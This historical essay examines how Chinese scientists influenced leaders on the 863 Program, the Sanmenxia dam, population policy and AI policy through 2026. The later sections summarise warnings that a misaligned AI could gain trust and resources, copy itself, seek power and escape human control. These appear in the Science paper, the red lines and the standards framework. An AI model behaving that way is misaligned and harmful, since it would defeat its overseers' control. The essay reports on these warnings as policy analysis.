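Biotechnology received the most money, which qualifies Feigenbaum's view that bomb makers remade Beijing's priorities. Veterans of the weapons programmes did write the letter, but they probably did not simply impose their own interests, since the four put biotechnology first on their list and none of them worked in it. Zhao had also been talking about genetic engineering since 1983, and he recommended bioengineering to the planners on 22 March. Toffler's forecast probably had its clearest effect on spending here,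 by influencing which fields the programme would support.

The influence of Star Wars is easier to see in the 863 Program's smaller military part, especially the laser research. Du quotes Wang Daheng as saying in 1999 that some people had questioned whether to continue a laser project, and that it survived a nationwide review.

The space programme's goals took much longer to settle. A committee appointed in 1987 wanted a space station with a crew, but opponents said that in a poor country the money would do more good elsewhere. The committee also could not agree on a vehicle. When it scored the options in July 1988, a space shuttle beat a capsule by 84 points to 83.69, but the committee later recommended the capsule. In January 1991 Liu Jiyuan, a deputy head of the aerospace ministry, had Deng's son-in-law Zhang Hong secretly pass another proposal to a relative of Deng's at a State Council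 meeting. Liu wrote that the choice was political and that scientists could not make it alone. Admiral Liu Huaqing also wrote to the leaders in support, and the Standing Committee approved the space station plan in September 1992. Even within an approved programme, scientists needed sponsors and family connections to get a decision.

### The intelligent computer

One of the 15 themes, number 306, was the intelligent computer. Its planners seem to have based their expectations largely on the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's government, companies and universities had launched in 1982. A contemporary Chinese summary, *The Fifth Generation Computer Is Being Developed in Japan*, explains that researchers under 35 were to build the machine in three stages over ten years. It was meant to solve problems by inference, manage a store of knowledge and interact with people through an intelligent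 interface.

The Japanese machine would apply rules to facts, whereas most computers were designed mainly for arithmetic. Suppose the machine is given the fact that a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, and a rule that these together suggest meningitis. It would infer that meningitis is suspected, then look for other rules that apply to suspected meningitis. The Japanese hoped to reach at least a hundred million such steps a second, more than a thousand times the speed of existing machines.

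But a faster machine can follow only slightly longer chains of reasoning. If ten rules might apply at each step, a chain of 12 steps has 10¹² possible paths. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Experts also had to write the rules by hand, including all the common sense that people use without noticing. By the time the Japanese project demonstrated its last prototypes in 1992, ordinary microprocessors had improved so much that few customers wanted special hardware for inference.

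China changed course before building a comparable machine. The theme's main laboratory was the National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems, whose director, Li Guojie, was chosen through Song Jian's commission. The centre's page, *National Research Center for Intelligent Computing*, lists parallel computers such as the Dawning-I among its main projects. According to ERCIM's *HPCN in China*, in 1993 the centre built the country's first computer with several processors sharing a memory. In 1995 it added a massively parallel one, in which many processors have separate memories and exchange messages. These were general-purpose machines, as useful for weather forecasting as for AI research, and a company founded in June 1993 sold them.

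Other researchers remained interested in intelligence but gave up the idea that the machine should work alone. *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology* (2004), from the Academy's Institute of Automation, links the Japanese and Chinese projects and notes that the goal of "intelligent automation" changed after them. As its title indicates, the new goal was cooperation between people and computers, which Qian Xuesen and Dai Ruwei had long recommended. Dai's colleagues at the institute therefore had a reason to see the Japanese failure as support for their approach.

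Experts could drop a bad forecast within a few years because no top leader had to admit a mistake. Du explains that groups of experts from different institutions made the technical and management decisions in each field, within a strategy set by the ministries. Toffler recommended AI to Chinese officials in 1988, along with computers, satellites and biotechnology, but no leader on record had staked his reputation on thinking machines. By contrast, the one-child policy, which the leaders had announced to the whole country, lasted more than three decades.

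### Changed beliefs and changed budgets

The evidence that Toffler changed Zhao's beliefs is better than the evidence that Qian changed leaders' beliefs about missiles or that Song changed them about population, because Zhao named Toffler as his source at the time, to the officials who would have to act on the ideas. Citing Toffler, an American who had renounced Marxism, also gave Zhao little added authority and exposed him to attack.

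Zhao already wanted faster growth and better technology. Toffler and the other forecasters convinced him that a great change was a few decades away, and that a poor country could prepare for it before it had finished industrialising. This was welcome news, since it made China's backwardness seem less of a handicap. Opponents of the idea were heard, and even got Toffler's book banned for a time, but they changed only how officials talked about the policy. Zhao still held the belief in October 1987, when he put the new technological revolution in his report to the party congress, and in September 1988, when he met the Tofflers and told them that he had adapted their ideas to China.

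It is less clear whether the four scientists changed Deng's beliefs. He had been calling science and technology productive forces since 1978, and he visited a microelectronics exhibition in February 1984. But in August 1978 he had cancelled China's first human spaceflight project and said the country should stay out of the space race. The policy of modest, practical projects that the scientists criticised was largely his own. They probably persuaded him that waiting had become more dangerous than spending. He gave no reasons in his note, though, and wrote it before the opposing camp could answer. The experts who met afterwards mostly discussed what the programme should contain, because Deng had already made clear he wanted one.

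Deng kept supporting the programme after he gave up his formal posts, and in April 1991 he wrote an inscription for it about developing high technology. Its survival after his death is weaker evidence of what anyone believed. Ma Songde (2006), a vice-minister of science, recalled in a speech that the State Council had decided in 2001 to continue it for a long time. The government merged it into a larger programme in 2016, but Bai Guangzu and colleagues (2024), in *Winning battle for key and core technologies in emerging fields*, still look to it for lessons on developing the technologies China needs now.

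Zhao's initiative of 1983 had produced research groups, lectures and reforms in how the state funded science, but no fund comparable to the 863 Program. Without the letter, China would probably still have spent more on these fields, because planners had put a short section on the new technological revolution into their draft of the next five-year plan in February 1984. A separate fund of 10 billion yuan was much less likely while the ministries were deadlocked, so the letter deserves most of the credit for the fund. But Deng could get a plan within seven months partly because Zhao had spent more than two years preparing for one. Ma Hong attended the meeting of planners that Zhao called on 22 March 1986.

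## Scientists whose advice leaders rejected or long ignored

In 1986 four scientists had Deng Xiaoping's son-in-law to deliver their letter, and the premier already agreed with much of it. Few scientists have had such help. The economist Ma Yinchu called for birth control in 1957 and lost his post three years later. Also in 1957, the engineer Huang Wanli argued against a dam on the Yellow River that soon began to fill with silt. From the early 2000s demographers asked the leadership to end the one-child limit, which it did only in 2015. Huang and the demographers were right on the main point in dispute, but this did little to make leaders listen to them.

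### Ma Yinchu and the 300 million births

Ma Yinchu, who had a doctorate from Columbia University, was president of Peking University and a delegate to the National People's Congress. In July 1957 the People's Daily published his "New Population Theory". The 1953 census had found about 600 million people, and officials thought the number was growing by 2 per cent a year. Ma suspected that growth had since sped up. He calculated that China would have 1.6 billion people in fifty years at 2 per cent growth, and 2.6 billion at 3 per cent.

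Ma worried more about investment than famine. By his figures, China consumed 79 per cent of its national income, which left 21 per cent for factories and machinery. If couples had fewer children, the country could invest more and give each worker better equipment. He wanted people to marry later and use contraception, but he opposed abortion. He also suggested rewarding couples who stopped at two children and taxing those who had more.

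In 1958 party theorists began to attack Ma as a disciple of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who taught that population tends to outgrow the food supply. He refused to recant and left the presidency in 1960. The party cleared his name in 1979. That August Guangming Daily, a newspaper for intellectuals, told his story under the headline "One Individual Wrongly Criticized, Three Hundred Million More Births".

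Whyte, Wang and Cai quote the headline and call the claim behind it a myth, because Ma was largely saying what the top leaders had already said. Zhou Enlai had recommended birth control at the party congress of 1956, and Mao had proposed a ministry for it about four months before Ma's article. In October 1957 Mao went further and sketched a ten-year programme, with three years of trials, three of expansion and four of universal application. He said that waiting until China had 800 million people would be too late. The party never labelled Ma a rightist. The government resumed its birth control efforts in the early 1960s and in 1964 set up a commission to lead them.

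Still, Ma did suffer for his views, and for a time the leaders did not want to hear them. By August 1958 Mao expected the Great Leap Forward to solve the food problem, and he told the Politburo that a population of more than a billion would be all right. Ma kept calling for birth control, as Mao had the year before. Mao's reversal delayed birth control in China by several years, but it would have happened even if someone other than Ma had been running Peking University.

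The legend that ignoring Ma had led to 300 million extra births suited the leaders of 1979. Six days after the Guangming Daily article, Vice Premier Chen Muhua called for zero population growth by 2000. The legend may have made it easier for readers to accept drastic limits as the scientific course, although Ma himself had recommended two children. Ma had prestige and a national platform in 1957, but in 1958 Mao no longer wanted his message. The leaders honoured him for it once they wanted to limit births again.

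### Huang Wanli and the Sanmenxia dam

The Yellow River carries loess, a fine soil that washes off the plateaus of north-west China. This silt settles on the plain downstream and raises the riverbed until the river breaks its dykes. Wang Peiqiong (2016), in *决策失误还是异化？* ("Decision-making mistakes or alienation?"), reports such floods in 316 of the 2,008 years up to 1840. In the 1950s planners hoped to end the floods by building a dam in the gorge at Sanmenxia to trap both the floodwater and the silt.

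Wang Huayun, the dam's chief advocate, was a party official with little technical knowledge who ran the Yellow River Conservancy Commission. Lin Xiuguang's *中国の政策過程と三門峡ダム* ("China's policy process and the Sanmenxia dam", 2009) describes how he reached Mao. In October 1952 Wang Huayun happened to be at a meeting of Henan's party committee when Mao's train stopped in the province, and the local leaders took him along to see Mao. When the two met again in February 1953, Mao asked how long the reservoir would last. Wang Huayun said 300 years, or 1,000 with soil conservation and smaller dams upstream. An aide later recalled how badly Wang Huayun had wanted Mao to approve the dam.

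The answer was far off. The river carried about 1.57 billion tonnes of silt past the site each year, according to measurements in *Case Study* (Wu, Wang and Xia, 2007). Settled silt weighs about 1.3 tonnes per cubic metre, so a year's silt would take up about 1.2 billion cubic metres. At that rate, even the largest reservoir the designers later considered, which held about 65 billion cubic metres, would have filled in about 54 years. Mao had asked the right question, but Lin notes that he made such trips without officials from the water or power ministries, who might have challenged the reply.

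Mao did not commit himself in 1953, and the Ministry of Water Resources at first rejected the dam because it would cost too much and displace too many people. Qian Zhengying, a later minister, admitted that the ministry gave way partly because it was competing with the power industry for control of the project. Zhou Enlai warned colleagues against talking lightly of a permanent cure for the river. But Liu Shaoqi and Chen Yun supported the dam, the Soviet Union agreed to design it, and the National People's Congress approved it unanimously in July 1955. Vice Premier Deng Zihui promised the delegates that the lower river would run clear within six years. An old saying held that the river would run clear when a sage appeared, and Lin suspects that the party wanted to be that sage.

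Huang Wanli sent his objections to the river's planning committee in May 1956, ten months after that vote. He was a professor at Tsinghua University who had trained in the United States and worked there for the Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams.

His argument was about where the silt would settle. In a common engineering formula, the amount of silt a river can carry depends on *U*³/*h*, where *U* is the water's speed and *h* its depth. If a dam doubles the depth and the width stays the same, the speed halves, and *U*³/*h* falls to a sixteenth. The river therefore drops much of its silt where it enters the reservoir. The deposit raises the bed, which makes the river above it flatter and slower, so more silt settles upstream, beyond the edge of the reservoir.

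Sanmenxia was an especially bad place for this. At Tongguan, about 114 km upstream of the dam, the river narrows from more than 10 km to less than 1 km, just below where the Wei River joins it. If the bed rises there, the Wei drains more slowly, drops its own silt and floods some of the best farmland in Shaanxi province. This also threatened Xi'an, the provincial capital.

Huang told the journalist Dai Qing in *Never Dam the Three Gorges* (1994) that nobody should dam a stretch of a main river where silt naturally settles. If the government insisted, he wanted it to leave outlets open at the base of the dam to flush the silt through. He accepted dams where the current scours the bed, as long as they did not block shipping or take farmland. Lin describes him as an opponent of all river dams, but Huang told Dai Qing he was not.

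The planners had considered silt. Chinese and foreign engineers had been warning about it since 1922, and the feasibility report of December 1954 estimated that the reservoir would last only 50 to 70 years. Wang Peiqiong concludes that the decision was not simply a mistake, because experts weighed the danger and nobody can fully foresee a large project's effects. This is fair to the planners' intentions, but their estimate assumed that soil conservation and ten smaller dams would halve the silt by 1967. In 1964 Zhou said that conserving the plateau's soil within five years was absolutely impossible.

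From 10 to 24 June 1957, after construction had begun, Zhou had about 70 specialists discuss the dam. Huang was almost alone in opposing it. Wen Shanzhang, a recent graduate, proposed a lower dam that would flood less land. Most of the others accepted the Soviet design, but some had private doubts. Li Fudu, a deputy head of the Yellow River commission, had said a week earlier that the dam might fail within fifty years if things went badly. At the conference, he supported the high water level the Soviet experts wanted. He later said that giving in to Zhou and a vice minister was the greatest regret of his life.

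Zhang Guangdou, who helped design the dam, also said later that the Soviet experts had been too powerful to stop. In 2003 he called the dam a mistake and said he had opposed it from the outset, according to *Dam designer calls for silt-plagued Sanmenxia to be shut down* (Haggart and Mu, 2003). His 1950 report only partly supports that claim, because he warned in it that silt easily fills reservoirs but also named Sanmenxia as one of the two best sites to start with.

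On 19 June, while the specialists were still meeting, the People's Daily reprinted a story in which Huang mocked bureaucratic officials and the intellectuals who flattered them. Mao's comment, "What kind of talk is this?", appeared above it. The published record of the conference contains no political attacks on Huang, but the water ministry's journal then ran six articles against him, one of which called his intentions vicious. The party labelled him a rightist, probably as much for the story as for his views on the dam. Wen had also opposed the Soviet design and said he suffered a great deal for it, but he was not labelled a rightist.

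The reservoir began to fill in September 1960. By March 1962 it had trapped 1.53 billion tonnes of silt, 94 per cent of what had flowed in, and the riverbed at Tongguan had risen by about 4.5 metres. Deposits extended up the Wei to 187 km from the dam. In October 1961 the Wei flooded about 17,000 hectares of farmland and surrounded 5,000 people. By October 1964 the reservoir had lost 42 per cent of its capacity below the 335-metre level. Officials had already moved about 400,000 people to make room for the reservoir, and Wu and colleagues write that a million more might have had to leave.

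Shaanxi suffered most of this damage. Its delegates complained to the National People's Congress in April 1962, and the province later appealed to Mao, who said the government might as well blow the dam up. In December 1964 Zhou called together more than a hundred officials and experts. Wang Huayun and the dam's former chief engineer still opposed altering it, but Zhou overruled them. He admitted that the leaders had approved the dam too quickly.

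By 1968 engineers had added two tunnels and turned four of the power station's pipes into silt outlets, but a fifth of the silt still stayed in the reservoir. In 1967 deposits choked the last 8.8 km of the Wei. In a second rebuilding, finished in 1973, engineers reopened eight outlets at the base of the dam that the original builders had sealed with concrete. The writer Shang Wei, whom Haggart and Mu quote, puts the cost at 10 million yuan per outlet. Shang also says that all twelve outlets were open by 1967, but engineers did not reopen the last one until 2000.

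The riverbed at Tongguan fell by 2 metres. Since 1974 operators have stored fairly clear water in the dry months and flushed out silt in the flood season. In an extract published by Three Gorges Probe (2004), Shang says Wen had wanted to run the dam this way in 1957. By 1978 the power station had a capacity of 250,000 kilowatts, compared with more than a million in the original design.

In 2003 another flood on the Wei affected about five million people. A vice minister of water resources put the main blame on the dam, and Xiang Hualong and Shen Zhujiang (2004), in *渭河下游渭南入黄段的防汛抗洪* ("Flood control on the lower Wei"), argued for abandoning it. But Wu and colleagues think the bed has risen since 1986 mainly because the river's flow has weakened. Where the experts worked may also have affected their findings. When the ministry asked four institutions how far the bed would fall if the dam released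 more water, a university in Shaanxi said 3.5 metres. The Yellow River commission, based in Henan, which benefits from the dam, said 1 metre.

Huang did not regain his standing after he was proved right. In 1964 he wrote to China's vice president, Dong Biwu, a friend of his father's. The ministry asked him for a rebuilding plan and participants at Zhou's conference heard him, but the government did not adopt his proposals. During the Cultural Revolution he did hard labour near the dam. Tsinghua did not let him teach again until 1998, when he was 87. Haggart (2002) contrasts the decades he was sidelined with the smooth career of an engineer who supported the leaders' large dams and eventually won a million-yuan prize.

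Huang had credentials, family connections and two weeks to make his case. But he spoke after the leaders had promised the country a clear river, and no ministry or senior official sponsored him. Even high rank might not have been enough, since Yu Guangyuan, a senior official, won only a compromise when he opposed paranormal research. Wang Huayun knew much less about silt than Huang, but he had met Mao first and told him what Mao hoped to hear. The leaders changed course only when the silt had done visible damage and a whole province was complaining.

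### The campaign to end the one-child limit

China's 2000 census found a total fertility rate of 1.22, far below the replacement level of about 2.1. The national birth planning commission, which enforced the one-child limit, decided that the census had missed many children, and officials raised the figure to 1.8. In 2007 the commission's spokesman, Yu Xuejun, acknowledged that a rate of 1.2 would make birth planning unnecessary. This account comes from *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026) by Yi Fuxian, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who led a campaign against the policy and harshly criticizes its defenders.

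The census had missed some children, because parents who broke the rules often hid them. Many independent estimates put the true fertility rate at around 1.5 or 1.6. Even that was well below replacement, so uncertainty about the exact figure was a poor reason to keep the limit.

An international group of researchers began appealing to the government in 2000 to relax the one-child policy, as Hvistendahl (2017) reports in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*. They could point to pilot areas that had allowed couples two children since 1985 without a baby boom. They also disputed the official claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births. The commission had assumed that without its policies China would have had 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998, instead of the actual 15.6. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang found that in 16 developing countries with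 birth rates similar to China's in 1970, the average had fallen to 22 by 1998. By that comparison, half of the reduction the commission credited to its policies would have happened anyway.

In 2004 a group of demographers proposed a gradual move to a two-child policy. Peng Peiyun, an unlikely sponsor, submitted the proposal to the leadership. She had run the family planning commission from 1988 to 1998, when its officials forced many women to have abortions. According to Yi, she had also helped persuade Jiang Zemin to put birth planning into law in 2001. The demographers put fertility at 1.6 children per woman and warned that immediately allowing every couple two children would take the population past 1.6 billion.

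Some scientists resisted even gradual change. Yi says, without citing a document, that Song Jian, whose projections had helped justify the one-child limit, persuaded Jiang Zemin to tighten it after 1989. After the 2010 census found a fertility rate of 1.18, officials raised the figure to 1.63, and Yu Xuejun and the demographer Zhai Zhenwu advised the Politburo to keep the birth rate low. In 2012 the government asked Yi for a long report that only the top leaders would see. He had predicted for years that fertility would stay below replacement even without limits. Seventeen official demographers forecast that letting every couple have two children would push fertility above 4.4. The leaders heard both sides and took a step small enough to be safe if the higher forecast was right.

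| Announced | New rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Two children if either parent is an only child | About 11 million couples qualified, but fewer than 2 million had applied by autumn 2015 |
| October 2015 | Two children for every couple, from January 2016 | Births rose in 2016, then fell for seven years |
| May 2021 | Three children for every couple | The population began to shrink in 2022 |

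Fertility never came near 4.4 children per woman. Even Yi overestimated it, forecasting 1.47 for 2023, when the actual figure was about 1.0.

No leader has said publicly which evidence changed his mind. The demographers' main arguments had changed little since 2004, so they do not explain why the leaders acted in 2013. But in 2012 the working-age population fell by about 3.5 million, so ageing was no longer just a forecast. Xi Jinping took over that November, and he had less reason than his predecessors to defend their decisions. In March 2013 the government merged the birth planning commission with the health ministry, which weakened the policy's main defender. The weak response to the first relaxation was then better evidence than any projection that a second would not cause a baby boom. The demographers probably helped by giving the leaders a ready explanation for these developments and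 some confidence that relaxing the rules was safe.

These researchers had academic standing, ways to send reports to top leaders and, for a time, a well-placed sponsor. But their message was unwelcome because it implied that officials had spent years forcing abortions and sterilisations on women for no good reason. The researchers also had no control over the official fertility figures, which leaders got from an agency that would have lost its main purpose if it had accepted the census results.

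## Scientists and the leadership's view of AI since 2017

China's demographers spent more than a decade telling leaders something they didn't want to hear. The scientists who proposed a national AI programme in 2016 had an easier task because Xi Jinping already wanted China to lead in new technology. In 2017 the government adopted much of their research agenda. Some Chinese scientists have since warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Xi now gives a similar warning, but it is much less clear that he learned it from them.

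### From "AI 2.0" to the 2017 plan

Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University, did the most to shape the research agenda. In late 2015, the Chinese Academy of Engineering began a strategic study of what he called "AI 2.0". Pan explained the term in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). Earlier researchers had mostly tried to make a single computer imitate a person. Pan thought the internet, sensors and large amounts of data had changed the conditions for AI, so the next stage would link computers with people, devices and one another.

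He picked out five fields: learning from big data; "cross-media" intelligence, which combines text, images and sound; pooling the work of many people over the internet; "hybrid" systems that join people and machines, much as Qian Xuesen had recommended; and autonomous vehicles and robots.

In February 2017 the government added AI 2.0 to its list of major science projects for 2030. That July the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan prioritised the same five fields as Pan's group had. Two groups would be unlikely to divide up AI this way by chance, so the planners almost certainly took the list from Pan's group. In November the Ministry of Science and Technology put Pan in charge of the committee that advised on carrying out the plan.

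Scientists were not the only people who wanted a plan. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, had called for a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015, before the Academy's study began. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told Paul Mozur of the New York Times in 2017 that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The White House published its own AI research strategy in October 2016. The match did not prompt the Academy's study, which was already under way, but it may explain why leaders were ready to listen to Pan's group.

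China would probably have had a national AI plan by 2018 even without Pan. He and his colleagues mattered mainly because they determined what was in it. None of the plan's five priorities singled out large language models, an important omission, although Google researchers had published the design behind today's models in June 2017, a month before the plan came out. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese officials had to catch up with a branch of AI that their advisers had not prioritized.

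### The two Politburo lectures

Two scientists have lectured to the Politburo on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke on 31 October 2018. He is an expert on video coding and directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has links to the military. Zheng Nanning, a computer-vision researcher and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, spoke on 25 April 2025. He had been a chief scientist in the 863 Program.

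Both men had contributed to a series of papers on AI 2.0 in early 2017, so the party chose its lecturers from the group that had supplied the plan. It also controlled what they said, as it did at other study sessions. A lecturer may go through three dress rehearsals, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

ChinaTalk nevertheless finds the choice of speakers encouraging because both had spoken about AI's risks. But the newsletter is too generous in comparing Xi's experts to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Gao co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI, but it appeared in 2021, three years after his lecture, so it isn't evidence of what he told the Politburo. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and has said that past technologies caused disasters. But he also lists giving machines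 self-awareness and emotions among the field's three great challenges, and he thinks researchers should achieve it. Hinton and Bengio would be more likely to find that goal alarming.

### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

Andrew Yao has gone much further than either lecturer. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2000 and left Princeton for Tsinghua University in 2004. In October 2023 he helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists his co-founders as Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu. At the group's second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants wrote that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

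In May 2024 Yao, Bengio, Hinton and others published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in the journal *Science*. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own, while research on controlling such systems lagged far behind. They warned that an AI pursuing the wrong goal could win people's trust, obtain money and computing power, and copy itself across networks until nobody could stop it, and that the result could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

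About three weeks later, Xi answered a letter that Yao had written to mark his twenty years at Tsinghua. Xi praised Yao's patriotism and teaching, and urged him to keep training talented people and producing new research. The published text does not mention the dangers of AI.

ChinaTalk takes the letter as one sign that scientists concerned about AI safety have influence with Xi. The letter does show that Yao kept official favour despite his warnings, which matters in a country where a professor could once lose his post for opposing a dam. But Xi had other reasons to honour Yao, a famous scientist who had given up an American career to teach in Beijing. The party had praised Qian Xuesen for similar reasons without adopting all of his opinions.

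### Official wording from 2017 to 2026

Xi and other leaders have said little about AI in public, so analysts compare each new statement closely with the last.

| Date | Occasion | Main aim | Risk and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council plan | Lead the world in AI by 2030 | Keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | Treat AI as a strategic technology | Assess potential risks; keep AI safe, reliable and controllable |
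| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | "Attach importance" to general AI | "Attach importance" to preventing risks |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Self-reliance and practical applications | "Unprecedented" risks; systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Openness and shared benefits | The same systems; AI must always stay under human control |

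The Politburo has appeared to mention AGI only once, in April 2023. The Chinese term it used, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AI that matches people at most intellectual work or merely AI with many uses. The second meaning fits ChatGPT well, which had been released five months earlier. In May, the Beijing city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and these measures dealt mostly with computing power, data and large language models. The Politburo was probably referring to such models too.

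Xi's language on AI risk has become more specific. In 2018 he asked officials to study and prevent potential risks, which didn't commit anyone to a specific action. In 2025 he called for three particular systems, and he repeated the call in Shanghai. He also spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks", meaning those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its use. He then said that China must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

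Officials have repeated the speech ever since. A Xinhua commentary two or three days later took its title from Xi's phrase "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability", and a People's Daily article was still building on the phrase on 1 December 2026. This repetition is evidence that Xi's words are now the official line, but little evidence of what the writers think, since they would repeat the line whether or not they agreed with it.

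"Controllable" is also ambiguous in Chinese policy. For more than a decade, officials have asked for "safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) computers and software, meaning equipment that foreign suppliers cannot tap or cut off. An official who promises controllable AI may be thinking of dependence on American chips. Xi's sentence about human control is harder to read that way, so it is better evidence of his concerns than the older slogan.

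Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, suspects the Shanghai speech was partly a performance for foreigners. He compares it with Xi's defence of free trade at Davos in 2017, after which China used trade to punish South Korea, Japan and Australia. But Xi had already called for the same monitoring and emergency systems when he addressed the Politburo at the 2025 study session.

### Phrases that scientists used first

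Several of Xi's expressions appeared earlier in scientists' work. In September 2021, almost five years before Xi's speech, an expert committee under Xue Lan, a Tsinghua public policy scholar, published ethical norms for AI. One norm was that people must be able to shut a system down at any time, so that AI always stays under human control.

But the Ministry of Science and Technology had appointed Xue's committee and approved its members, and the 2017 plan had already asked for controllable AI. The committee may have been restating an official demand more carefully. When scientists and officials write documents together, the scientists can be the first to publish a phrase they didn't come up with.

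ChinaTalk offers a second example. Xue led a report that described AI safety as a "global public good", something that benefits every country whether or not it has paid. In April 2025 Xi called AI itself an "international public good". In ChinaTalk's reading, Xi was promising poorer countries access to Chinese technology, whereas Xue wanted governments to share the work of preventing accidents. Xi had also called his Belt and Road construction programme an international public good in his report to the 2022 party congress, so he need not have got the expression from Xue.

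The same problem affects the three systems Xi asked for in 2025, which cover monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk notes that they resemble documents from the new China AI Safety and Development Association, which proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that might endanger humanity. But the Chinese government prepares for most disasters this way, and the Emergency Response Law of 2007 has chapters on all three. Xi may have heard about dangerous AI thresholds from scientists, or his staff may have applied the government's usual planning for floods and epidemics to AI. Xue could have contributed in both ways, because he lectured to the Politburo on emergency management in 2019.

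There is a closer match lower in the government. In March 2024, Yao and his colleagues drew red lines for AI, which included copying or improving itself without human approval and seeking power. That September, a national standards committee on cybersecurity said in its AI safety framework that a future system might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. These fears are unusual and have no precedent in flood control, so the committee probably took them from AI researchers, though possibly foreign ones. OpenAI had discussed tests for self-copying and power-seeking when it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

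### Do the leaders expect AGI?

The American debate over slowing AI down depends heavily on what China's leaders expect from AI. Thompson (2026) asked a dozen experts about this in *How China Thinks About AI*. He notes that several AI specialists had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

Others think AGI is central to Beijing's strategy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have argued for years that China is pursuing AGI by several routes, including research modelled on the brain. The state does pay for such research. Xi also wants to plan computing power nationally, which a government would need to do whether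 it was aiming at AGI or only wanted AI in its factories and hospitals.

The evidence for this second, more modest aim is stronger. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" programme set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but no target for how intelligent they should be. ChinaTalk concludes that Xi put no particular emphasis on AGI at the 2025 session, and that his stress on applications rules out any single technological goal. Three months after that session, he complained to a conference on cities that local projects were always the same few things, and asked whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric cars. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, quotes the remark alongside other doubts about AI among the Chinese elite. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political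 economist Di goes further and compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. He sees China's advantage in giving its models away to developers around the world.

Public documents would not reveal a secret project, however. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk points out that China hid its bomb and satellite programmes at first, and that an AI model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Nobody outside the government knows how much computing power the country has. The leaders could therefore be further along in their thinking than they admit, though none of this is evidence that they are.

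A third group of analysts thinks that safety-minded scientists have gained influence. ChinaTalk wrote in 2025 that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top". In its July 2024 decision on reform, the Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI safety. Even the People's Daily now publishes worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. On 9 January 2026 it printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

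Developers now teach a model human values largely by having people rate its answers and training it to produce answers they prefer. Zeng told the People's Daily (2026) that this would very probably fail with a superintelligence. He hoped such a system could develop its own moral intuition and empathy, because rules imposed from outside would be less reliable. He wanted an international body with real powers, and said it was better to go slightly slower than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. In February, China Daily published an English version for foreign readers, *Superintelligence development* (2026).

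The government has not taken the advice to slow down. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, China dismissed what it regarded as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). At the same time, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers. He named six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

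The party has always feared losing control of information and of the public, and this may explain some of the leaders' worries about AI, which could help its opponents weaken that control. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI cannot be separated from the need to preserve party control. A leader can fear losing control in this way without having thought about an AI with goals of its own. But this fear doesn't explain all of the leaders' worries. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry researchers at the American AI company Anthropic.

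The adoption reading fits the government's targets best, and the third reading explains why the government's language about risk has changed since 2023. The two are compatible, because a leader can want AI used throughout industry and also want someone to watch for disasters. The claim that AGI is central probably fits some Chinese laboratories better than the Politburo.

### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

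On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the party's theory journal, published the most striking official warning so far, that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. In such an explosion, AI becomes good enough at AI research to design a better system, which designs a still better one, and so on faster than people can follow. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the AI safety researcher Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs 2026), collects the reactions.

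Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others read the article as only the journal's view and see no change in policy. It did not call for slower development. The meaning of its key term, *zhineng baofa*, is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which might mean little more than rapid progress.

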